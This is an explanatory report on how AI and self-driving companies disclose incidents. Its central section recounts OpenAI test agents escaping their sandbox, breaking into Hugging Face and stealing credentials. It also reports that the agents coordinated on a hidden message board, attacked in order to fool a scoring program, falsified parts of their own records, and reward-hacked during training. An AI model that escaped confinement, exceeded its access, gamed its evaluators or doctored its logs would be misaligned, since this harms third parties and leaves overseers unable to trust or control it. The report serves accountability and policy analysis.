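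Anthropic had revised this definition in July to specify that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. The company reasoned that the threshold should capture runaway acceleration, but admitted that this had proved difficult to define.

In August the public version of the report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR thought this understated the acceleration. By METR's calculation, the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, which in the policy's example would mean about 76-fold growth instead of 81-fold. "Less than 2" was true, but a reader would not have guessed how close the figure was to 2. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards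 thinking that it had not.

The insider and the outsider therefore largely agreed about the facts. They disagreed about how the public version presented them, and only someone with the private version could have spotted the difference. METR could not tell the public everything either, because Anthropic redacted some material, including its forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

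On 10 November Anthropic declared in a filing to investors for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company that misleads investors can face expensive lawsuits, which may have encouraged frankness. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic had admitted that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration until afterwards.

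On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This costs more than shelving a single model, and Anthropic had dropped the promise to do it from its policy nine months earlier.

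## OpenAI's account of its models' intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when some of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The models were running as agents, each using software tools to work through a task on its own. They copied private data and login credentials, and it took OpenAI about a week to realise what they had done.

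Hugging Face could see what the intruders did on its servers, but it didn't know whose agents they were. OpenAI had most of the other evidence, including the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI therefore had to explain harm it had caused, and it could decide how much to publish and who could check its account.

### Who knew what, and when

This timeline draws mainly on the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, and on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

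| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team notices some of this at around the same time. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to agents in a hacking test who are using an internal system as a message board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | Staff find that someone has gained administrator control of the same system. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials. |
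| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| 8–9 July | Agents get out to the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out on 13 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion and says it does not know which model was behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to start shutting down the test. |
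| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its first public statement. |
| 28–29 July | OpenAI adds details and announces an outside investigation. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports. |

OpenAI had several warnings before the intrusion began. It said the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not understood the significance of the message board. It also accepted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

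On 17 July OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a possible victim of the attack, and nothing it has published suggests that anyone at OpenAI yet suspected the company's own models. This is strange, because Hugging Face had just described an attack by a swarm of autonomous agents, apparently built on a tool for security research, and OpenAI's staff had twice in the previous three weeks dealt with agents misusing the company's own network.

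The two companies worked out together on 20 July that OpenAI's models were behind the intrusion. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its own investigation. OpenAI's extra information had been of little use for a week because nobody had connected the records.

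### The first statement and the later ones

OpenAI (2026) titled its statement of 21 July "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". OpenAI was franker in the statement than in the title, saying that its models had carried out the intrusion and that it had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. It credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's servers, and described its own findings as preliminary.

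In July, OpenAI gave no dates for the intrusion and did not mention any earlier warnings. It described the break-in and then wrote that "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally". A reader would have concluded that the team had caught the intrusion at Hugging Face. But according to the August report, the team had discovered agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. That alert came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the intruders out, and OpenAI at first saw no link between the two incidents.

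Journalists supplied the missing timing. Reuters reported on 24 July that, according to its sources, OpenAI had not noticed the intrusion for a week (cited in Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal found that about ten days had passed between the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation to Hugging Face (cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*).

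On 28 July OpenAI added to its account. It said the "pre-release model" in its first statement was a research prototype that it had never meant to release, which was somewhat reassuring for customers. It also disclosed, less reassuringly, that the agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, and into a few more accounts during other tests. The next day OpenAI said that the security firm CrowdStrike was helping to check its findings and that two research groups would examine how the models had behaved.

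In August, OpenAI disclosed the most damaging facts, including the warnings it had missed and the scale of the intrusion. Agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI also found that it may have helped teach the models this behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a case from training in which an agent broke into a program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward. An outsider could not have discovered this case without OpenAI's training records.

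Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's report still left out the exact instructions the company gave the agents, as well as the messages between agents that its own staff had shown at a security conference on 5 August. Forlini also found the report much less technical than the one Hugging Face had published in July.

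### Six days inside OpenAI

The outside investigators were two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI agreed at the outset that they could publish the broad terms of their work, so METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail how such an arrangement works.

METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence, worth about $400,000 at OpenAI's prices. This is a weaker conflict of interest than a fee, since METR could hardly have used it to pay salaries. However, OpenAI supplied both the evidence and the main tool the investigators used to analyse it.

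OpenAI also set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI explained the start and end dates by saying that agents first gained administrator control of the internal system on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. But the period excluded the warnings in May and the whole week in which OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents' work.

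Within that period METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was reasonable, and METR's answer was broadly yes. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the required way, and an impossible task pushes agents to look for ways to cheat.

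The investigators could assess the agents' behaviour, but they agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had gone, or how well OpenAI had investigated it and planned to prevent another. They also did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training.

METR's access to evidence improved greatly over time. The original plan was a single two-day visit at the end of July, and that visit began with about 80 transcripts (records of what an agent did and thought). By the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, METR had about 285. It then took a random sample of 100 messages from the agents' message board and tried to identify who had written them. Of the 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, METR could trace only three to an agent in its collection of transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the collection held roughly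 30% of the relevant activity.

METR had already offered to publish on incomplete data as long as it could describe the gaps, but OpenAI invited the investigators back on 15 and 16 August and gave them much more complete data, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. This time METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them. The extra data also changed the findings, because METR learned only on this third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records.

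About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the research prototype, which OpenAI had switched off and encrypted. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. Disabling a model that has just broken into another company is sensible, but it meant that METR could not rerun the model to see whether it would do the same again, or something worse.

The other 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR also used to read the transcripts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so a model that took part in the intrusion helped determine what the human investigators saw. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but was not confident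 that it would have noticed a lie.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the finished report apart from the broad terms. It allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. In return, METR could state on the first page what was missing. METR wrote there, in substance, that OpenAI cut nothing that mattered to the conclusions except where the text indicates a cut. This gives readers more than they got with METR's GPT-5 report, which OpenAI could have blocked.

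METR also disclosed a pressure that rules on redaction cannot remove. Its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and it worried that a painful investigation might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. METR wrote that these concerns affected its judgment calls during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. Unlike the auditors Moore and colleagues describe, METR noticed the pressure, but readers still can't tell which sentences would have been harsher without it.

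### What the investigators added

OpenAI had revealed the message board at the conference on 5 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

METR also corrected OpenAI's account of the motive. In July OpenAI had said the models broke in to get the solutions to their test. According to METR, the agents had already found a way to produce the answers, within hours of setting up the message board. But they wrongly believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that program. For a company that relies on tests to decide which models are safe, a model that tries to deceive the scorer is a more serious problem than one that looks up the answers.

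At least 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though the ones METR found were all small trials that were easy to spot. The agents seemed to be thinking about the scoring program and rarely tried to deceive people. METR also searched all the transcripts for agents that tried to alert a human. It found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had hardly addressed OpenAI's organisational failures. He thought it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when. US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 9 September and asked, among other things, whether it had restricted the investigators' access to any information.

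METR had described how it would prefer such incidents to be investigated in a post on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposals. Companies would log every such incident and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. The researchers would be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also have a model retrained without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

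METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. OpenAI gave it the transcripts and in-depth conversations with nine researchers, but no access to the main model or the training data, so by METR's own standard this was a narrower investigation. The access was still far greater than outsiders had obtained after earlier incidents, and METR called it an excellent precedent.

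### What the law would have required

No AI law required OpenAI to report the intrusion. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. But as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains, the duty generally applies only if an incident kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the office said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold".

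SB 53's definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, except in tests designed to bring out that behaviour. The argument that this part applies to the incident looks weak. OpenAI did design its test to measure hacking, not deception, and the agents did falsify records, a finding METR published after the official spoke. But the falsified entries were small trials aimed at a scoring program.

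From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours. But it defines an incident largely as California does, so it probably would not have covered this intrusion.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act did not yet apply in July. Even if it had, it probably would not have covered the prototype, because it concerns high-risk AI systems on the European market and the Act exempts most research and testing before a product goes on sale. Under Article 73, a company must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A separate article already required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". That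 article might fit better because GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but only if the damage to Hugging Face was serious enough to count.

Each deadline depends on what the developer knows. If a law covered the intrusion and required OpenAI to report it within 72 hours or 15 days, the due date would vary greatly depending on which event the period was counted from.

| Event that starts the clock | 72 hours | 15 days |
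|---|---|---|
| 27 June: staff trace an alert to agents in a hacking test | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July: staff find that an internal system is under outside control | 8 July | 20 July |
| 13 July: the intrusion at Hugging Face ends | 16 July | 28 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion | 23 July | 4 August |

If the deadlines ran from OpenAI's own discovery on 20 July, the public statement of 21 July would have met both comfortably. A developer that monitors its models badly would always have this defence, because it discovers fewer incidents and discovers them later. Running the deadlines from when the harm occurs would remove the defence but punish companies for missing deadlines they could not have known about.

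In the second row, a 72-hour report on the compromise of 5 July would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A law would require that report only if it covered serious failures of control inside a company even when no outsider had yet been hurt. The law might also count the 72 hours from when a competent developer should have recognised the failure, though regulators and companies would then argue about what competence required.

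A report to the state might not have reached Hugging Face. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain SB 53 reports through records requests, and companies can ask for trade secrets to be blacked out. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a summary of the incidents reported to it. California requires companies to disclose data breaches, but that duty falls on the company that was hacked.

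### Failing to notice and declining to tell

The evidence that OpenAI failed to notice the intrusion is strong, and most of it comes from OpenAI. The company had monitored models' reasoning mainly when staff used them for coding, and had paid less attention to research tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also says staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. METR's agreement kept it from assessing either claim.

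There is much less evidence that OpenAI was unwilling to disclose the intrusion. It told Hugging Face on the day it connected its models to the intrusion and told the public a day later, although the AI laws did not require it to. The day before its public statement, it had disclosed a separate case in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

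OpenAI's promptness is weaker evidence of candour than it seems, because Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement and had the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, which made silence dangerous. A better test is what a company discloses when no victim is already investigating, and OpenAI's record there is weaker. It told the public about the warnings of May, June and early July only after the intrusion had become news. Mission Local mentions a Reuters report that tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company.

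The decision of 27 June falls somewhere between the two failings. OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' behaviour, looked into it and let the test continue. They may have honestly thought it harmless, since nothing had visibly left OpenAI's systems. But the company wanted the results, and stopping the test would have delayed them. OpenAI has not published the reasoning behind the advice.

OpenAI has since asked California to toughen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, and California's has opened an investigation. Unlike METR, the two attorneys general don't need OpenAI's consent to ask why the test continued.

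## Self-driving firms that hold the evidence of their own crashes

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet. The next day Cruise told regulators about the collision but did not volunteer that the car had dragged her. Cruise held most of the evidence, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face intrusion, but this crash happened on a public street, and several agencies had the power to demand the car's video.

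After California suspended its permit, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with regulators. Cruise (2024) published the firm's report the following January. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, so the report shows almost hour by hour who knew what.

### What Cruise knew by morning

At about 9:29 p.m., a human driver in a Nissan hit the woman, knocking her into the robotaxi's path, and drove off. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so instead of staying put, the car started to pull over with the woman underneath.

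Cruise learned of the dragging in pieces. A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped, and took more than 100 photos and videos. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), a study based on the law firm's report, the remote assistance team seemed to know almost immediately, but the people managing the crisis had to find out for themselves. At 3:45 a.m. Cruise's director of systems integrity worked out from the car's data that the dragging had happened and posted this in a chat channel with 77 employees. A full 45-second video had been available since 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system didn't alert anyone until 6:28. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the company met officials that day.

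Senior managers were preoccupied with news coverage. Early stories had blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, and Cruise was showing journalists a video that ended before the car dragged the woman, and telling them that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting her. At 6:45 a.m. Cruise's leaders discussed correcting this public account and decided against it. Press staff kept giving reporters the false statement into the afternoon, although some of them now knew it was false. The head of communications argued that Cruise owed the press nothing because it was sharing everything with regulators.

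### What each agency saw

Cruise planned to play the full video to officials, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. The main agencies were the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety nationally, and two California agencies that issue permits, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

| Officials, 3 October | Video | What Cruise said about the dragging |
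|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office, 9:05 a.m. | Full video, with connection problems | Nothing |
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | Interrupted before the car moved again | Nothing |
| DMV, 11:30 a.m. | Disputed: most Cruise staff recalled the full video, but the DMV said it ended at the first stop | Nothing, though some staff recalled a technical term for pulling over |
| CPUC, by phone, about 12:30 p.m. | None: Cruise's employee said he offered it, and the CPUC's analyst denied this | Nothing |
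| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | Full video, without problems | Confirmed it when they asked |

Before the NHTSA meeting, a Cruise lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team prepared an answer in case it came up. During the meeting, the presenter's home internet connection failed, and at one point he paused the video to take questions and forgot to restart it. Another lawyer told a colleague afterwards that the video had cut out before the car moved again, and expected NHTSA to ask about this once it had the complete version. Cruise sent the complete video at 1:40 p.m.

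An hour later Cruise filed a written report, which had to give "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The paralegal who wrote it did not know about the dragging. Cruise sent the draft for approval to two lawyers who did know, but the final version replaced "launching" the pedestrian with "deflecting" her and still did not mention that the car had dragged her. In its next report, about a week later, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It described the dragging in a third report on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

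The afternoon meeting with city officials is the best evidence in Cruise's favor. When the video worked, the officials quickly asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, and Cruise said yes. Two Cruise employees were also seeing the video for the first time, and one said noticing the movement was like a "jolt of lightning". Cruise could reasonably have expected other officials to notice it too. But Cruise knew that NHTSA had not seen the ending, and nobody described it to the agency.

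### How the omission came out

NHTSA found the omission by watching the video it had requested from Cruise, according to an agency statement quoted in SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024). The public learned of the dragging from Forbes, whose reporter had heard about it from Aaron Peskin, the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. The reporter asked Cruise to let him see the video, but Cruise decided not to respond, and Forbes published the story on 6 October.

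The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. On 10 October it asked for footage from all nine cameras. Three days later Cruise showed it a six-camera version without the clearest angles of the movement. DMV officials insisted on the original, which Cruise uploaded that day. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, in part because of both the car's behaviour and the omission.

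Quinn Emanuel, a law firm whose clients were Cruise and GM, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. The firm had not interviewed any regulators. It also reported second-hand accounts that an employee said "we dodged a bullet" after the DMV meeting. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed that Quinn Emanuel quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length in its report but did not mention GM's.

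In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission was part of a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold off for three years if the company meets its terms. It doesn't flatly contradict what the law firm found about the meetings, because it concerned the written report and companies sometimes admit things to avoid a trial. Still, the lawyers Cruise paid had seen much of the same evidence and reached a milder conclusion. Their factual record has held up better than that conclusion, and prosecutors gave Cruise credit for making the record public.

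The fines were small for a company of this kind. Cruise paid $500,000 under the agreement with prosecutors and $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which also required regular reports on its operations, software and traffic violations for at least two years. It paid another $112,500 to settle with the CPUC, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Losing the permit did more damage. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 of its driving systems. Its chief executive resigned and it laid off 900 people, about a quarter of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and the competition.

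### The order that makes companies report

Cruise had to file those written reports under NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order. The order covers both self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and brake while a human remains responsible. NHTSA's older rules left large gaps. For example, a manufacturer did not have to report a death unless someone had claimed that a defect was involved.

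NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, gives companies five days to report a serious crash on a public road if the vehicle's driving automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash. A crash is serious if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For self-driving cars, a crash also counts if a vehicle has to be towed away, and companies report most crashes with lesser damage monthly.

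The five days start when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. This is stricter than the EU's rule for AI incidents.

NHTSA publishes most of what companies send. A company may ask it to withhold three things as confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. The company must justify each request and mark the specific passages. But Cruise left the dragging out of its narrative, and outsiders would find an omission like that hard to notice if the narrative were withheld.

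Before 2025, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day and send an update within ten days. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains why the agency relaxed these rules. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, but NHTSA often took several days to follow up. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a notable crash. NHTSA estimates that the paperwork now takes the industry 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319.

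Cruise's conduct fits poorly with that last reason. The company contacted NHTSA within hours but left out the most important fact in the resulting meeting. Under a five-day deadline, its first written report would have been due on 7 October, the day after the Forbes article.

NHTSA also stopped requiring separate crash reports from the manufacturer and the operator of the same car, unless one of them has materially different information. It said duplicates had little value and sometimes caused confusion. That may be true of most crashes, but a second company's report could occasionally reveal something the first left out.

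The 2025 order runs for three years. In 2025 NHTSA planned to propose a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. It has since asked to extend its approval to collect the reports for three years. Consumer Reports responded in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that mandatory reporting remains essential.

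A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can face a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. At that rate, leaving one report uncorrected for 31 days, as Cruise did with its first report, would cost at most about $864,000.

### Tesla's late reports and missing data

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because the company had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. Most of those reports had been due within one or five days. Tesla said that a problem with its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the problem. NHTSA planned to investigate the cause, and to check whether any reports were still missing and whether the late ones were complete.

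Tesla's explanation may well be correct, since a company trying to hide crashes would be unlikely to report a batch of them later. But Tesla holds the records that would confirm it. Tesla has also used the confidentiality option heavily. The narratives of Tesla's 2025 robotaxi crashes were redacted in NHTSA's public data, and the company has argued in court that detailed crash data would help its competitors.

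A Florida lawsuit raised the more serious question of whether Tesla had hidden crash data. In April 2019 a Tesla with Autopilot on ran through a junction in Key Largo while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car had sent Tesla a record of the crash within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs' lawyers that it did not have the data. The lawyers hired a hacker, who recovered it from the car's computer, and Tesla then found the copy on its servers. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data clumsy but denied any attempt to hide it.

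That month a jury found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed the driver, who had his foot on the accelerator, and said it would appeal. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The case was mainly about Autopilot's design and how Tesla had promoted it, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Tesla withheld the data deliberately. Tesla has another interest in what crash data shows, because it insures some of the cars it builds.

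### Which of these checks exist for a language model

In the Key Largo case, the plaintiffs could search the car itself for the missing data. Someone harmed by a chatbot that runs on the developer's servers has nothing similar to search. The user may have saved the conversation, which can be strong evidence of what the chatbot wrote. But it doesn't show the developer's hidden instructions to the model, or whether the same thing happened to many other people. A user who was planning a crime also has a strong reason to delete the conversation.

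Independent witnesses are also rarer for chatbots than for cars. One of Cruise's engineers pointed out that anyone could have deduced the dragging by comparing video from before the impact with a bystander's video of where the car ended up, but most conversations with a chatbot have no bystanders. AI agents leave more traces because they act on other people's computers, and a business that builds a product on a developer's model may keep its own logs. Police can also demand a developer's records, but only if they realise that a model was involved, which is harder to notice when a chatbot gives harmful advice than when a car crashes.

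US law punishes false records in federal investigations whatever the product, so an AI developer could in principle face the same charge as Cruise. California's SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. These laws matter most when an agency is already asking questions. NHTSA was entitled to a report because the car had hit a pedestrian, regardless of who was to blame. SB 53 sets a higher threshold for requiring a report.

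The DMV was also able to take Cruise off the road within a month of the crash because driverless cars need a permit, but no US agency issues permits for chatbots. The national security grounds that the federal government used against Claude Fable 5 would be hard to apply to a developer that had only left something out of an incident report.

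## Tesla's insurance of the cars it builds

Tesla sold car insurance in 13 American states in 2025, mainly to people who drive Teslas. The company that builds the car and writes its driving software therefore also estimates how likely the car is to crash, sets the owner's premium and decides what to pay after an accident. Tesla ought to be close to the best case for a company insuring its own products, because no other insurer collects so much data from its cars. Tesla's insurers also have to file accounts, so outsiders can check how well the arrangement has worked as a business.

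### From the car's sensors to the monthly bill

Tesla owns three insurance companies, each covering different states. It used to rely mostly on policies written by another insurer, State National, whose share of the business fell from 85% in 2022 to 24% in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026).

In most of these states the premium depends partly on a Safety Score from 0 to 100, which Tesla calculates from the car's own data. Tesla's *Safety Score* page gives the formula. It starts with a prediction, P, of how many collisions the driver would have in a million miles:

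P = 0.328 × 1.259^B × 1.181^D × …

B measures hard braking, and D measures how often the car has shut off its driver-assistance software because the driver misused it. Each extra point of hard braking raises P, the predicted number of collisions per million miles, by about 26%. Five similar terms cover sharp turns, tailgating, late-night driving, speeding and seat belts. The score is 118.83 − 57.44P. A driver with no bad habits has a P of 0.328, or one collision in about 3 million miles, and scores 100. New customers start at 90, which corresponds to one collision in about 2 million miles.

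Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance software. It can drive on highways and city streets, but a human has to supervise it at all times. Tesla North's *Tesla Insurance Update* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Tesla launched a version of its driving score that counts every mile driven with FSD on as 100, beginning with new policies in six states. Someone who scores 70 at the wheel but uses FSD for 80% of their miles gets a combined score of 94. A careful driver who scores 90 and never uses FSD keeps that score and, other things being equal, pays more.

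Tesla says it derived the formula from 26.5 billion miles of driving, but the formula predicts collisions only for miles driven without FSD. Tesla assigns FSD miles a score of 100 by rule, and the page gives no calculation to support that number. Tesla also excludes the five seconds after a driver takes over from the software. This is fair to a driver who has to brake hard because FSD missed something, but it means the near miss does not affect the score.

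Some customers instead get a discount of up to 10% on certain types of cover, depending on how much they use FSD, according to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for Insurance*. In California, Tesla does not use the Safety Score to set premiums.

### What Tesla promised and what it stands to gain

Tesla's finance chief said in 2021 that the company had used its "enormous amounts of data" to build a model that predicts collisions, Quartz reported. The next year, chief executive Elon Musk said he hoped to offer same-day repairs because Tesla also repairs cars, and that after an accident "there's no argument". The possible benefit that matters most for safety is that a carmaker that owns the insurer bears the cost of crashes it could help prevent. Tesla says it uses claims data to make its cars safer.

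But Tesla also sells FSD, at $99 a month in 2025. *This IIHS Top Safety Pick Winner May Also Cost The Most* (Frank, 2026) puts the average cost of insuring a Tesla Model 3 at $308 a month, so a 10% discount would be worth at most about $31. If the discount persuades an owner to subscribe, the group takes in $68 more a month, before the cost of running the software, even if FSD prevents no crashes. An insurer with no software to sell would lose the $31. Tesla also loses the $31 when the owner would have subscribed anyway, so the conflict of interest is strongest for customers who are undecided about FSD.

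The cost of insurance claims gives Tesla some motive to make FSD safer, but it has a much larger financial motive to convince investors that the software is safe. A Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2026), described self-driving at scale as a central promise behind Tesla's stock-market value of $1.6 trillion. A 1% change in that value is $16 billion, almost 90 times what Tesla's insurance business lost in 2025.

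When an outside insurer pays for a crash that a defective car caused, it can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Tesla's insurers would have to make that claim against their own corporate group, using evidence that the group holds.

### More paid out than taken in

Customers paid $1.37 billion in premiums for Tesla insurance in 2025, 40.7% more than the year before. About $1.04 billion went to Tesla's own three insurers and the rest to State National. The three insurers had a loss ratio of 100.4%, meaning that claims slightly exceeded premiums even before counting running costs. The ratio for American private car insurance as a whole was 61.5%. To match that ratio with the same claims, Tesla would have had to charge about 63% more (100.4 ÷ 61.5 = 1.63).

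The total combines companies with very different results. The underwriting results here (profits or losses before investment income) come from Coverager's *Tesla's licensed carriers report 2025 results*, and the loss ratios come from S&P Global.

| Company | States in 2025 | Premiums, 2025 | Loss ratio, 2024 | Loss ratio, 2025 | Underwriting result, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Insurance Company | California, Illinois | $732.5m | 116.8 | 115.6 | −$188.6m |
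| Tesla Property & Casualty | Texas and six others | $201.5m | 98.6 | 66.7 | +$33.8m |
| Tesla General | Arizona, Nevada, Oregon, Virginia | $102.9m | 105.1 | 76.4 | +$7.7m |

Figures in Coverager's *Tesla’s licensed carriers report Q2 2026 results* add up to an underwriting gain of about $53 million for Tesla's insurers in the first half of 2026, compared with a loss of about $113 million a year earlier. The loss ratios were 94.5% for Tesla Insurance Company, 30.6% for Tesla Property & Casualty and 39.5% for Tesla General. These ratios include the cost of handling claims, so they are not directly comparable with S&P's.

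The last two figures are misleadingly good. An insurer has to estimate what past crashes will eventually cost it, and any change to those estimates counts in the current year's result. In 2026, partly because it began making these estimates state by state, Tesla added $67.2 million to the expected cost of old claims at Tesla Insurance Company and subtracted $44.9 million at the other two. Without those revisions, the ratios would have been roughly 80 for Tesla Insurance Company and 60 to 65 for the others. The revisions cost the group about $22 million overall, so they don't explain its return to profit.

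### Why premiums fell short

Tesla's high loss ratio means only that its premiums were low relative to claims, which could have several causes. It doesn't show that Tesla's cars crash often or that FSD is dangerous.

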